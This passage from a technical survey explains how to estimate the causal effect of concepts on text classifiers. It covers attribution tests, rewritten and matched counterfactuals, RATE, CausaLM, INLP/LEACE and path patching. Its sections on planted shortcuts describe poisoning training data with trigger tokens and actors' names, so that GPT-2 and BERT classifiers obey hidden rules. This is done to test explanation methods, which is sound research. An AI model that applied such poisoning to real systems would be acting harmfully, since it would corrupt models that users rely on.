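Small edits are nevertheless a good source of hypotheses. In one enthusiastic film review, MiCE changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction became negative even though all the praise remained. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. When the target prediction was negative, the tokens that MiCE removed most disproportionately included 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. When the target was positive, 4/10 was removed most disproportionately. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the written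 score and could ignore the rest of the review.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Attribution methods often produce conflicting scores. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which a gradient method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, LIME and gradient times input both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. To find out which methods to trust, we need a classifier whose predictions we can already explain.

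The researchers planted a shortcut so that they would know which tokens mattered most. They added artificial tokens to copies of real texts, set the labels according to a rule about those tokens, and mixed the copies into the training data, which grew by 20%. In the simplest rule, one token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the hardest, the order of two tokens determines the label. To check that the classifiers had learned the rule, the researchers tested them on texts where only the rule predicts the label. Classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones, and a faithful method should rank them first.

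The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for SST-2. It covers BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
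| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient worked best for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. It found at least 99% of the planted tokens on seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule. Small choices in applying a method mattered as much as the method itself. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length reduced the score for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.42 on the one-token rule. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 on the same test with the mask token as baseline, but 0.29 with zeros.

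A method that succeeded on the one-token rule could still fail on the others. For the LSTM on IMDb film reviews, gradient times input identified the planted tokens perfectly under the one-token rule, but found only 35% of them when the rule involved a second token. All three rules concern particular tokens, which suits methods that score tokens. Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and the word-overlap rule in NLI would be just as hard to see.

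Artificial tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, instead planted actors' names in film reviews, so that a "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews, of which about 0.3% contained a planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the bad one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% with the original actor to 33% with the good one. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified every positive review with the bad actor and every negative review with the good one.

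Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores that attribution methods gave to the two names. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME on one measure of separation and better on another, and it needs one pass through the model instead of LIME's 3,000. It finds the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to the tokens it came from. Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 handled these names, so its success needs confirming elsewhere. They also warn that when a model uses the whole sentence, the method may attribute the prediction to a final full stop where the information has collected. The results support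 using LIME to check a suspected name, though GPT-2 is very small by current standards. They don't show that LIME would rank the name first in a review, since the test compared scores for names only.

Users often don't know which spurious feature to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs, and trained some networks that relied on the planted feature and others that did not. When they knew about the tag and gave the network an image containing it, attribution methods usually highlighted it. But the methods also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the methods' explanations and an ideal explanation showing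 only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that did not. None of the methods detected the blur reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted feature, the median rating was 4 without explanations. With explanations, it was 3 among people who had not been warned about such features. The explanations may have made these people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw results from TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names, gave a median rating of 2.

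These results concern images, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes them, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. For text, there is some evidence that pooling many explanations helps. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) used SST-2 with a planted two-token rule and grouped the texts by which words had high attribution scores. One of the three groups isolated the texts that contained both planted tokens, even though the grouping used no information about the rule. However, the planted tokens do not occur in ordinary text, so they are easier to notice than a habit of phrasing or an actor's name.

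## Estimating a concept's effect from rewritten or matched texts

Deleting words is a poor way to study a concept, because a concept often isn't tied to particular words. In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", an example from Gat and colleagues, deleting "rude" removes the complaint but doesn't turn it into praise. A longer review may express its opinion of the service through a forty-minute wait, a wrong order and a shrug, and no single deletion removes it. Other concepts affect the whole text. In a second dataset, Gat and colleagues studied the age, gender and job of people who wrote tweets, which can influence spelling, vocabulary and subject matter at once. Calderon and Reichart therefore treat explaining the influence of concepts as a different task from explaining the influence of the raw input.

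An analyst can have a language model write the counterfactual text, which Gat and colleagues call generation, or look for a similar existing text, which is matching. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs, and the analyst can reuse the same texts to compare several classifiers.

### Generating the counterfactual text

The analyst starts by drawing a causal graph. For restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues assume that the unrecorded circumstances of the visit influence four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept influences both the review and the diner's star rating. Other unrecorded factors determine the review's style and length.

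The graph shows which variables to hold fixed. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, these variables must not include anything the concept influences, and they must block every path between the concept and the output that begins with an arrow into the concept. One such path leads from service back to the visit, then to food, to the text and to the classifier's output. Holding food, ambiance and noise fixed blocks all of these paths. The star rating must be free to change because service influences it. A writer who had to improve the service but keep the rating at three stars would have to make something else worse.

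The analyst then asks a language model to rewrite the review, changing the service from negative to positive and keeping the other three concepts the same. The classifier's output for the rewrite minus its output for the original estimates the individual effect (ICaCE), and the average of these differences over many reviews estimates the CaCE.

The table shows a correct rewrite from Gat and colleagues and an invented faulty one. The predicted ratings are also invented.

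| Text | Food | Service | Ambiance | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | good | bad | good | 3.0 |
| Correct: "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | good | good | good | 4.2 |
| Faulty: "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter." | good | good | not mentioned | 3.7 |

The correct rewrite gives an effect of 1.2 stars, while the faulty one gives 0.7 because it also drops the praise for the decor. The faulty rewrite is fluent and makes the requested change, so the mistake is easy to miss unless someone checks the other concepts.

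Gat and colleagues tried three rewriters: ChatGPT with instructions only, ChatGPT with three human edits as examples, and T5, a much smaller model that they trained on many human edits. T5 gave the best estimates, but training it requires a collection of paired texts that few projects have.

### Letting other concepts change

In the restaurant graph, no concept influences another, but Gat and colleagues also give a medical example in which one does. A patient writes to an online clinic about a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so loss of taste counts as a confounder when the analyst studies the cough. Coughing can make the throat sore, so the sore throat is a mediator.

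For the direct effect of the cough, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep the other two symptoms fixed. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and told it that a cough could affect the throat. One of the resulting texts left the sore throat almost unchanged, and another reduced it to "a slight soreness". A milder cough could lead to either outcome, but the total effect depends on how often each occurs, and the researchers concede that a language model may get those proportions wrong. They suggest generating several texts and perhaps weighting them by the correct probabilities, though this weighting requires knowing those probabilities.

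Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on artificial CVs, where gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro change the concept with no other guidance, with everything else held fixed, with only the confounders held fixed, or with the confounders held fixed and the mediators that might change named in the prompt. They call the last prompt the best, but in their results the error was slightly lower when everything else stayed fixed (0.54 against 0.57). This is surprising because the true effects in their data include the changes in mediators. Gemini's changes to the mediators may have been less accurate than leaving them alone. It did not have the equations that produced the CVs, and Toker and colleagues argue that such edits reflect a language model's general assumptions instead of the process behind the data.

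### Matching with an existing text

Matching needs a candidate set, a collection of texts in which the concept already has the desired value. For the lobster review, these are reviews that praise the service. An encoder φ, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, places the original and every candidate in an embedding space. The match is the candidate whose numbers point in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

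match(x) = the candidate x′ with the largest cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

An ordinary encoder gives a high score to any text with similar wording, including one that differs in a confounder. Gat and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder for each concept to rank candidates in this order:

1. A counterfactual: "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."
2. A valid match, which has the same values for the other concepts: "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service."
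3. A faulty counterfactual, which changes the wrong concept: "Excellent lobster and rude waiter."
4. A poor match: "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food."

Ranking a valid match above a faulty counterfactual is hard because the faulty counterfactual shares far more words with the original. ChatGPT wrote the correct and faulty counterfactuals for training. Small classifiers predicted the concepts in ordinary reviews, and the researchers used these predictions to sort the reviews into valid and poor matches. They also used the classifiers to remove supposed counterfactuals in which another concept had changed.

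Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when a text x is closer to a positive set P than to a negative set N:

L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σₚ exp(s(x, p)/τ) / (Σₚ exp(s(x, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(x, n)/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The four kinds of text form six pairs. In each pair, the higher-ranked kind is P and the lower-ranked kind is N, and the total loss is the sum of the six terms.

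Training an encoder on counterfactuals also teaches it to match texts on length and style, because a counterfactual usually keeps both from the original. This matters if, for example, a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. Matching only on the four concepts leaves differences in length to chance, and these average out in a large sample but can distort the estimate in a small one. But when the candidates were all ordinary reviews, leaving out parts of the loss made no significant difference, so a simpler loss may be enough in that case. The full loss helped only when the candidates also included correct or faulty rewrites.

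Even the best match usually differs from the original in many ways. The cozy pizzeria has the right concepts but different food and a different writer. Gat and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over the K best matches m₁, …, m_K:

estimated effect = (1/K) Σₖ f(mₖ(x)) − f(x)

They used K = 10. For one classifier they examined more closely, their method's error fell until K reached about 20, then rose as the average included less similar reviews. Averaging over several generated rewrites also helped.

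### Simpler matches and what they cost

The simplest reasonable method, Approx, matches texts on predicted concepts instead of embeddings. Classifiers predict the concepts in each text, and the analyst randomly picks a candidate that agrees with the original on every concept except the one under study. In the lobster example, any review that praises food, service and ambiance and doesn't mention noise would qualify. If no candidate qualifies, Toker and colleagues allow one mismatch. They also tried a softer version that compares the predicted probabilities of all the concepts, so it always finds a nearest candidate.

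Researchers can also match texts on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a case has the treatment given its other features. In medicine, it is used to compare patients who were equally likely to receive a drug. Gat and colleagues tested a version that uses the whole review to estimate the probability that the service was good, then matches reviews on that probability. It did no better than picking candidates at random, probably because most reviews state whether the service was good, so the score is close to 0 or 1 and carries little information about the food.

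Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation. For 100 reviews, their matching method took 0.27 seconds, while ChatGPT without examples took about 245 seconds. For a single review, matching was roughly 30 times faster than T5 and 80 times faster than ChatGPT. These times exclude training the encoder, which itself requires rewrites from a language model.

Speed matters more for a service that must explain each prediction immediately than for a one-off audit. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

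### Wrong graphs and missing matches

Neither method reveals mistakes in the causal graph. If the analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder and holds it fixed, the result is a direct effect mislabeled as a total effect. Omitting a confounder usually does less harm with rewriting than with matching, because a careful rewrite starts from the original text and tends to keep features that nobody listed. A match chosen on the listed concepts may differ in unlisted ones, such as price. If high prices tend to accompany good service, the estimated effect of service will then include the effect of price.

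In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to learn a causal graph instead of assuming one. The graph describes how a language model gets from a text to its prediction, not how the text came about. The model under study proposes concepts that distinguish its predicted labels and records which labels each concept supports in each text. It then rewrites every text in a chain of up to eleven rounds, changing one concept at a time, to produce combinations of concepts that the original data lack. A causal discovery algorithm infers the arrows from the enlarged dataset. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers could check only whether their graphs were stable and predicted the model's behaviour well, and a graph can pass both checks with some arrows wrong.

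Matching also fails when the candidate set has no good match, which is the positivity problem again. A nearest-neighbour search still returns a text in this case, so the analyst should check how similar it is before trusting the estimate. Generating a text avoids the need for a match, but the new text may describe a kind of restaurant that was absent from the classifier's training data.

### Side effects and habits of the rewriter

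Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals rank effects correctly on average, whatever the causal graph. They also prove that a method that uses only the texts, the outputs and the recorded values of the concept can fail, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true ranking without changing any of those data. The first proof depends on their definition of an approximate counterfactual x̃:

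f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, where ε averages zero

Real rewriters make errors that don't average out to zero. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a language model made a news text more informal by changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". It also added filler phrases, which lengthened the sentences and changed the reading difficulty. An analyst who used such texts to measure the effect of formality would partly measure the effect of sentence length.

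Rewriting with a language model has some side effects whatever the analyst asks for. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports how such rewriting changed the output of classifiers that predict an author's traits. After rewriting, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older, was less extraverted and had stronger moral concerns. The shift in predicted age was large, at 1.09 standard deviations. If an analyst asks for a version by an older writer and compares it with the original, some of the difference will come from the rewriting itself. Averaging over ten rewrites doesn't remove this bias, because all ten have it.

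### Checking and correcting the rewrites

One remedy is to restrict the edits and reject bad ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers and can be treated much like text classifiers. A language model quotes the words that show a behaviour in the higher-scoring of two answers. The rewriter then removes the behaviour from that answer and adds it to the lower-scoring one, changing other passages only where coherence requires it. Comparing the removal with the addition can reveal edits that work in only one direction.

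Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues accept a rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two other concepts changed with it, depending on the setting. Otherwise the model receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, up to five times. The check covers only the listed concepts. In their example, a headache that "gets worse in the light" becomes a headache "since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light but adds when the headache began. The same model writes, checks and classifies the texts, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

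Rare rewriting mistakes can matter more than their frequency suggests. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find which irrelevant attributes sway language models that grade answers, and derives an upper bound on the error that faulty rewrites can cause. The bound treats accidental changes to the quality being graded separately from other unintended changes. Some of its terms grow with the square root of a fault's frequency, so a fault in 1% of rewrites can contribute a factor of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

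Reber and colleagues correct for the rewriter's habits by rewriting twice. For a text x whose concept has the value c, the usual estimate compares the rewrite with the original. Their method, RATE, compares it with a second rewrite that restores the old value:

usual estimate = f(Re(x, c′)) − f(x)

RATE = f(Re(x, c′)) − f(Re(Re(x, c′), c))

Re(x, c′) is the rewrite of x with the concept set to c′. The rewriter produced both texts in the second line, so any side effect of rewriting that affects them equally cancels out.

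To test this, the researchers chose a concept that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change the first letter, it also corrected the errors without being asked. A reward model scored one original, "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", at −7.6 and its rewrite, which began "Great to see", at −5.6. The usual estimate compares these two scores, so it wrongly attributes the two-point difference to the first letter. RATE compares the first rewrite with a second one, which began "It was great" and also scored −5.6, so its estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the bias of the usual estimate grew with the number of typing errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

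The benefit was smaller in a test on an ordinary sentiment classifier. The researchers estimated the effect of review length, which they expected to have almost no effect, and made length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated in the data. Comparing long with short reviews then gave badly misleading results. Estimates from single rewrites stayed close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimates did not drift.

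Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their influence on the output simply adds to that of the concept. The first assumption can fail if the rewriter adds sentences when it makes a review polite and cuts them when it makes one rude, because the estimate then includes the effect of the difference in length. The second can fail if the classifier responds to rudeness only in carelessly written reviews and the rewriter tidies up the writing. The researchers present the proof as showing only that the method can work in some circumstances.

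A placebo edit controls for a model's response to any change in the text, regardless of what was changed. In a question-answering study, *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) masks the correct answer in one copy of a passage and an unrelated stretch of text in another. It then subtracts the second effect from the first to cancel the effect of the mask itself.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use paraphrases as the placebo. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Without that comparison, the gender swap would have looked like evidence of bias. The paraphrase should alter about as many tokens as the targeted edit, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one question about whether patients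 could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the proportion of tokens changed rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than that of a paraphrase, and none of the five involved gender. They warn that this doesn't prove there is no effect, since the study had only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

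The paraphrase comparison matters most for counts of changed answers and for effects on single texts. Random reactions to wording always add to the number of changed answers, but they tend to cancel in an average of signed differences such as the CaCE. For example, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Few answers changed because the model's probabilities were usually far from 50%.

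## Changing a concept inside the model's representation

A classifier built on a language model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and its last layer converts that vector into probabilities. An analyst can therefore remove a concept from the vector, or change the concept's value, without editing the text, and see how the prediction changes.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) used this approach because the language models of the time could not write reliable counterfactual texts. That reason is weaker now, but the approach still has advantages. It can handle concepts that are hard to rewrite in the text. For example, a doctor's long-winded style runs through a whole clinical note, and replacing the long words could change the medical content. Changing the representation also avoids any systematic patterns a rewriting model would add, and it can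 show where in a network a concept has its effect. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial language models usually don't have.

### Training a model to forget a concept

Feder and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier for political news. Its predictions may seem to depend on adjectives when they really depend on the politician being discussed, because writers use harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike. Measuring the effect of adjectives requires removing information about them from the representation while keeping information about the politician.

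CausaLM does this by giving a copy of BERT further training on four tasks. Two come from BERT's original training: filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third is to predict the control concept, here the politician, which gives BERT a reason to keep that information. The fourth is adversarial. A small network tries to predict the treated concept from BERT's vectors, while BERT learns to produce vectors from which the network cannot. BERT's training minimises this loss:

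loss = L(masked words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

Each L measures how badly the model does at that task, and λ controls how strongly the training pushes BERT to forget the concept. The researchers then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and run both on the same texts. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities across all labels. The average of these sums over all texts is the estimated effect.

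For the experiments on gender and race, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 short texts from 42 templates, each labelled with a person's mood. The counterfactual of "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" for gender is "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". For race, Sara becomes Nia, a name that suggests a different race. Race was the control concept for gender, and vice versa. The data came in three versions, in which the concept's correlation with mood was almost zero, weak (about 0.07) or stronger (about 0.24).

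| Concept and its correlation with mood | Effect of editing the text | CausaLM | Naive difference | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
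| Race, stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The naive difference compares texts that have the concept with texts that don't. Nullspace projection, explained below, is another way to remove a concept, but it doesn't use a control concept.

Every CausaLM estimate was within 0.04 of the true value, and the method clearly detected the classifier that had learned to rely on race. But it overestimated five of the six effects, and its estimate for race in the first version was more than three times the true value. Random disagreements between two separately trained classifiers probably contribute to the overestimates, since absolute differences cannot cancel out. A small estimate from CausaLM is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the concept.

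Using two classifiers also means that the comparison partly shows what a different classifier would have done, because the second one learns its task without the concept and may come to rely on something else. The extra training does not seem to be the problem, since Feder and colleagues got very similar results when they gave the comparison model the same further training without the adversarial task.

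The CausaLM paper acknowledges another mismatch. Editing the text replaces one gender with another, whereas CausaLM compares a vector that encodes gender with one that ideally doesn't. The experiment on adjectives in reviews avoids this mismatch because the edited texts have no adjectives. In that experiment, CausaLM estimated an effect of 0.385 when the true value was 0.397, and 0.603 when it was 0.634.

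An analyst without edited texts can still check which concepts were removed from the altered BERT's vectors. Classifiers trained to recover gender or adjectives from these vectors did only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points. These checks cover only the concepts the analyst lists.

### Projecting out a direction

Training a copy of BERT for every concept takes a lot of compute. Linear erasure keeps the trained model and changes its vectors with a simple calculation. The restaurant example from the first section shows how. That classifier responds only to service, and 90% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 10% of those that criticise the food. Suppose the classifier represents each review as two numbers, one for food and one for service, each 1 for praise or −1 for criticism. Its output is 0.5 +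 0.3 × service, which gives 0.8 or 0.2 as before.

To erase food, the analyst finds a direction d that predicts whether a review praises the food, and subtracts the part of each vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − [(h · d) / (d · d)] d

With d = (1, 0), a review that praises both moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The output stays at 0.8, which correctly shows that food has no effect.

A direction learned from the data can easily be different. The average vector is (1, 0.8) for reviews that praise the food and (−1, −0.8) for those that criticise it, so the line between them has direction d = (1, 0.8). Projecting out d moves (1, 1) to about (−0.10, 0.12), and the output falls from 0.80 to 0.54. Over all 200 reviews, the output changes by 0.24 on average, although the true effect of food is zero.

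This happens because the projection gives both groups of reviews the same average vector. When the output is a linear function of the vector, the groups must also have the same average output. Here the averages go from 0.74 and 0.26 to 0.5 for both groups. The projection removes the entire naive difference of 0.48, all of which came from service.

The analyst can avoid the mistake by holding service fixed. Among reviews that praise the service, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which differ only in food. As with matching, the analyst has to know which concept to hold fixed.

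### From repeated projection to LEACE

Real vectors have many more dimensions, and a new classifier can often still predict the concept after one projection. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the procedure. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace (the set of vectors it maps to zero), and trains another classifier on the result. It continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

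One test of INLP used vectors for 7,500 words with male associations and 7,500 with female ones. Before erasure, a linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still achieved 85.0%, which means much of the gender information remained in a nonlinear form.

Whether such traces matter depends on where the analyst erases the concept. If only a linear output layer follows, it cannot use them, but if the erasure is at an earlier layer, the rest of the network may be able to. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the gradients of neural-network classifiers to choose each projection.

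Many rounds of projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single well-chosen projection for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection blocked linear prediction of gender about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, makes the choice of projection exact. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, describe the result behind it: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the concept has zero covariance with every number in the vector. For a concept with two values, the covariance is

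Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of texts with the first value and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two groups. It is zero only when the averages are equal. A formula gives the required projection without any training, and LEACE chooses the version that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with k values, it needs to remove at most k − 1 dimensions.

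LEACE thus guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept, but this guarantee does not cover confounding. In the restaurant example, equal averages produced the false effect of food.

### When erasure removes too much

In amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues from the first section, the analyst erases a property with INLP. If accuracy then drops, the analyst takes this as evidence that the model was using the property. But accuracy would also drop if the erasure had removed something else the model needs.

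Kumar, Tan and Sharma (*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, 2022) show that this can happen even under favourable conditions. They assume that separate parts of the vector hold the concept and the task's own features, and that the concept's part predicts the concept perfectly. A common kind of linear classifier chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the task's features also help separate those examples, using them widens the margin. The classifier therefore gives them some weight even though this doesn't improve its accuracy, and the projection then damages those features.

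To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained RoBERTa only on examples with one value of the concept, so that the concept could not help predict the label. One classifier predicted whether an NLI hypothesis contradicted its premise, and the concept was the presence of a negation word. Erasing the concept should not have changed this classifier's accuracy, but INLP eventually reduced it to chance whenever the data used for the erasure contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers used the concept.

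Running INLP for many rounds is a harsh test because each projection can shrink the vectors further, but stopping early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used a dataset of artificial texts in which the concept, sentence length, agreed with the label 80% of the time. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a text's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. The projection had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

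They also tested adversarial training alongside task training. On the tweets, the resulting classifier relied on the author's gender or race about as much as one trained the ordinary way. This result doesn't carry over directly to CausaLM, which trains adversarially before the classifier learns its task and adds a control concept. As Feder and colleagues suggest, the control concept may explain much of CausaLM's advantage over INLP in the table above.

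### Replacing one value with another

Erasing service from a vector doesn't show what the classifier would do if the service were bad. For that, the vector has to encode bad service. Lemberger and Saillenfest construct such a vector by splitting the original into two parts. One part, x⊥, contains no linear information about the concept, and they leave it unchanged. The other part, x∥, contains that information, and they replace it with a prediction:

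new x∥ = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

Here z is the desired value of the concept. Linear regression finds W(z) and b(z) from texts with this value, so for z = "bad service" it learns how the two parts are related in reviews that criticise the service. The new vector is the one expected, on average, for a text that has the same x⊥ and criticises the service.

The method assumes that nothing else influences both the concept and the rest of the text, which is false in the restaurant example. Setting food to "bad" moves a review that praises both food and service from (1, 1) to (−1, −0.6). The food value is now right, but the service value has fallen too, and the output drops by 0.48, the same as the full naive difference.

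Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the effects of their vector changes with those of real text edits, using classifiers that apply logistic regression to BERT's final vectors. On the restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues, changing service from negative to positive in the text raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars, while changing it in the vector raised it by 2.02. For ambiance the figures were 1.24 and 1.73, and for food 1.83 and 2.15. Correlations between the aspects would produce overestimates like these, since diners who like the service tend to like other things too. But such correlations don't explain why the vector estimate for noise was too low, at 0.53 instead of 0.73.

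The results for gender were more puzzling. Lemberger and Saillenfest extended the mood dataset of Feder and colleagues and measured effects as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. When gender was correlated with mood in the training data, editing the texts gave an effect of 0.225 and changing the vectors gave 0.280. Without the correlation, editing the texts still gave 0.159, but changing the vectors gave only 0.013.

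The small estimate may be partly right. Each edit also replaced one first name with another, and because the measure uses absolute changes, changes in BERT's output caused by the names themselves count towards the 0.159. Without a placebo edit, such as swapping one woman's name for another's, the gap could mean either that the new vectors fail to capture a real effect of gender or that the edits exaggerate it.

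The evidence is weaker for individual texts than it first appears. In the correlated gender data, the estimated and true effects had a correlation above 0.75 within a subset containing 66% of the texts. But Lemberger and Saillenfest found this subset by leaving out the texts where their vectors and the real edits led to the most different predictions. An analyst without edited texts cannot make that selection.

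The method can still find patterns worth checking. Lemberger and Saillenfest changed the gender in the vectors of online biographies and looked at the male interior designers whom the classifier then labelled correctly. It had originally labelled 38% of these men as architects. The method also recovered eight of the ten most affected occupation pairs that an earlier study had found by swapping words such as "he" and "she".

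A causal proxy model, introduced in 2022, is a second model trained to imitate the original classifier on ordinary texts. In one version, each concept also gets its own section of the proxy's internal vector. During training, researchers copy the service section from the vector for a review that describes bad service into the vector for a review that describes good service. They train the proxy to return what the original classifier returns when someone edits the second review to describe bad service. After training, researchers can copy the section instead of writing a new text. But the training requires many pairs of original and edited texts, or close substitutes for them, and the explanation applies to the original classifier only to the extent that the proxy imitates it.

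### Tracing a concept through the network

The methods so far estimate how much a concept matters. Causal mediation analysis asks which parts of the network carry its effect. It treats a component, such as one attention head, as a mediator between the text and the output. In the notation of the first section, the component's indirect effect is

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

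The text stays as x*, but the component takes the value it would have had for the altered text x. In a neural network, this only requires storing the component's value from a run on x and inserting it into a run on x*.

Vig and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. According to Feder and colleagues, the study compared the model's probabilities for male and female pronouns and examined how information flowed through the model's components. They point out that it relied on sentences altered by hand, so it shares the difficulties of writing counterfactual texts.

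Eshuijs and colleagues used a related method, path patching, on the GPT-2 classifiers that they had trained on film reviews with planted actors' names. They took 200 positive reviews containing the "bad" actor, whose name had appeared only in negative reviews during training. For each one they made a second version with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens. They then ran the classifier three times:

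1. On the review with the bad actor.
2. On the version with the random name, storing the output of every component.
3. On the review with the bad actor again, with one component's output replaced by the stored one.

If "positive" scores higher in the third run than in the first, that component carries some of the name's influence. Path patching also controls which later components receive the replacement, so it can separate a component's direct influence on the prediction from its influence through other components.

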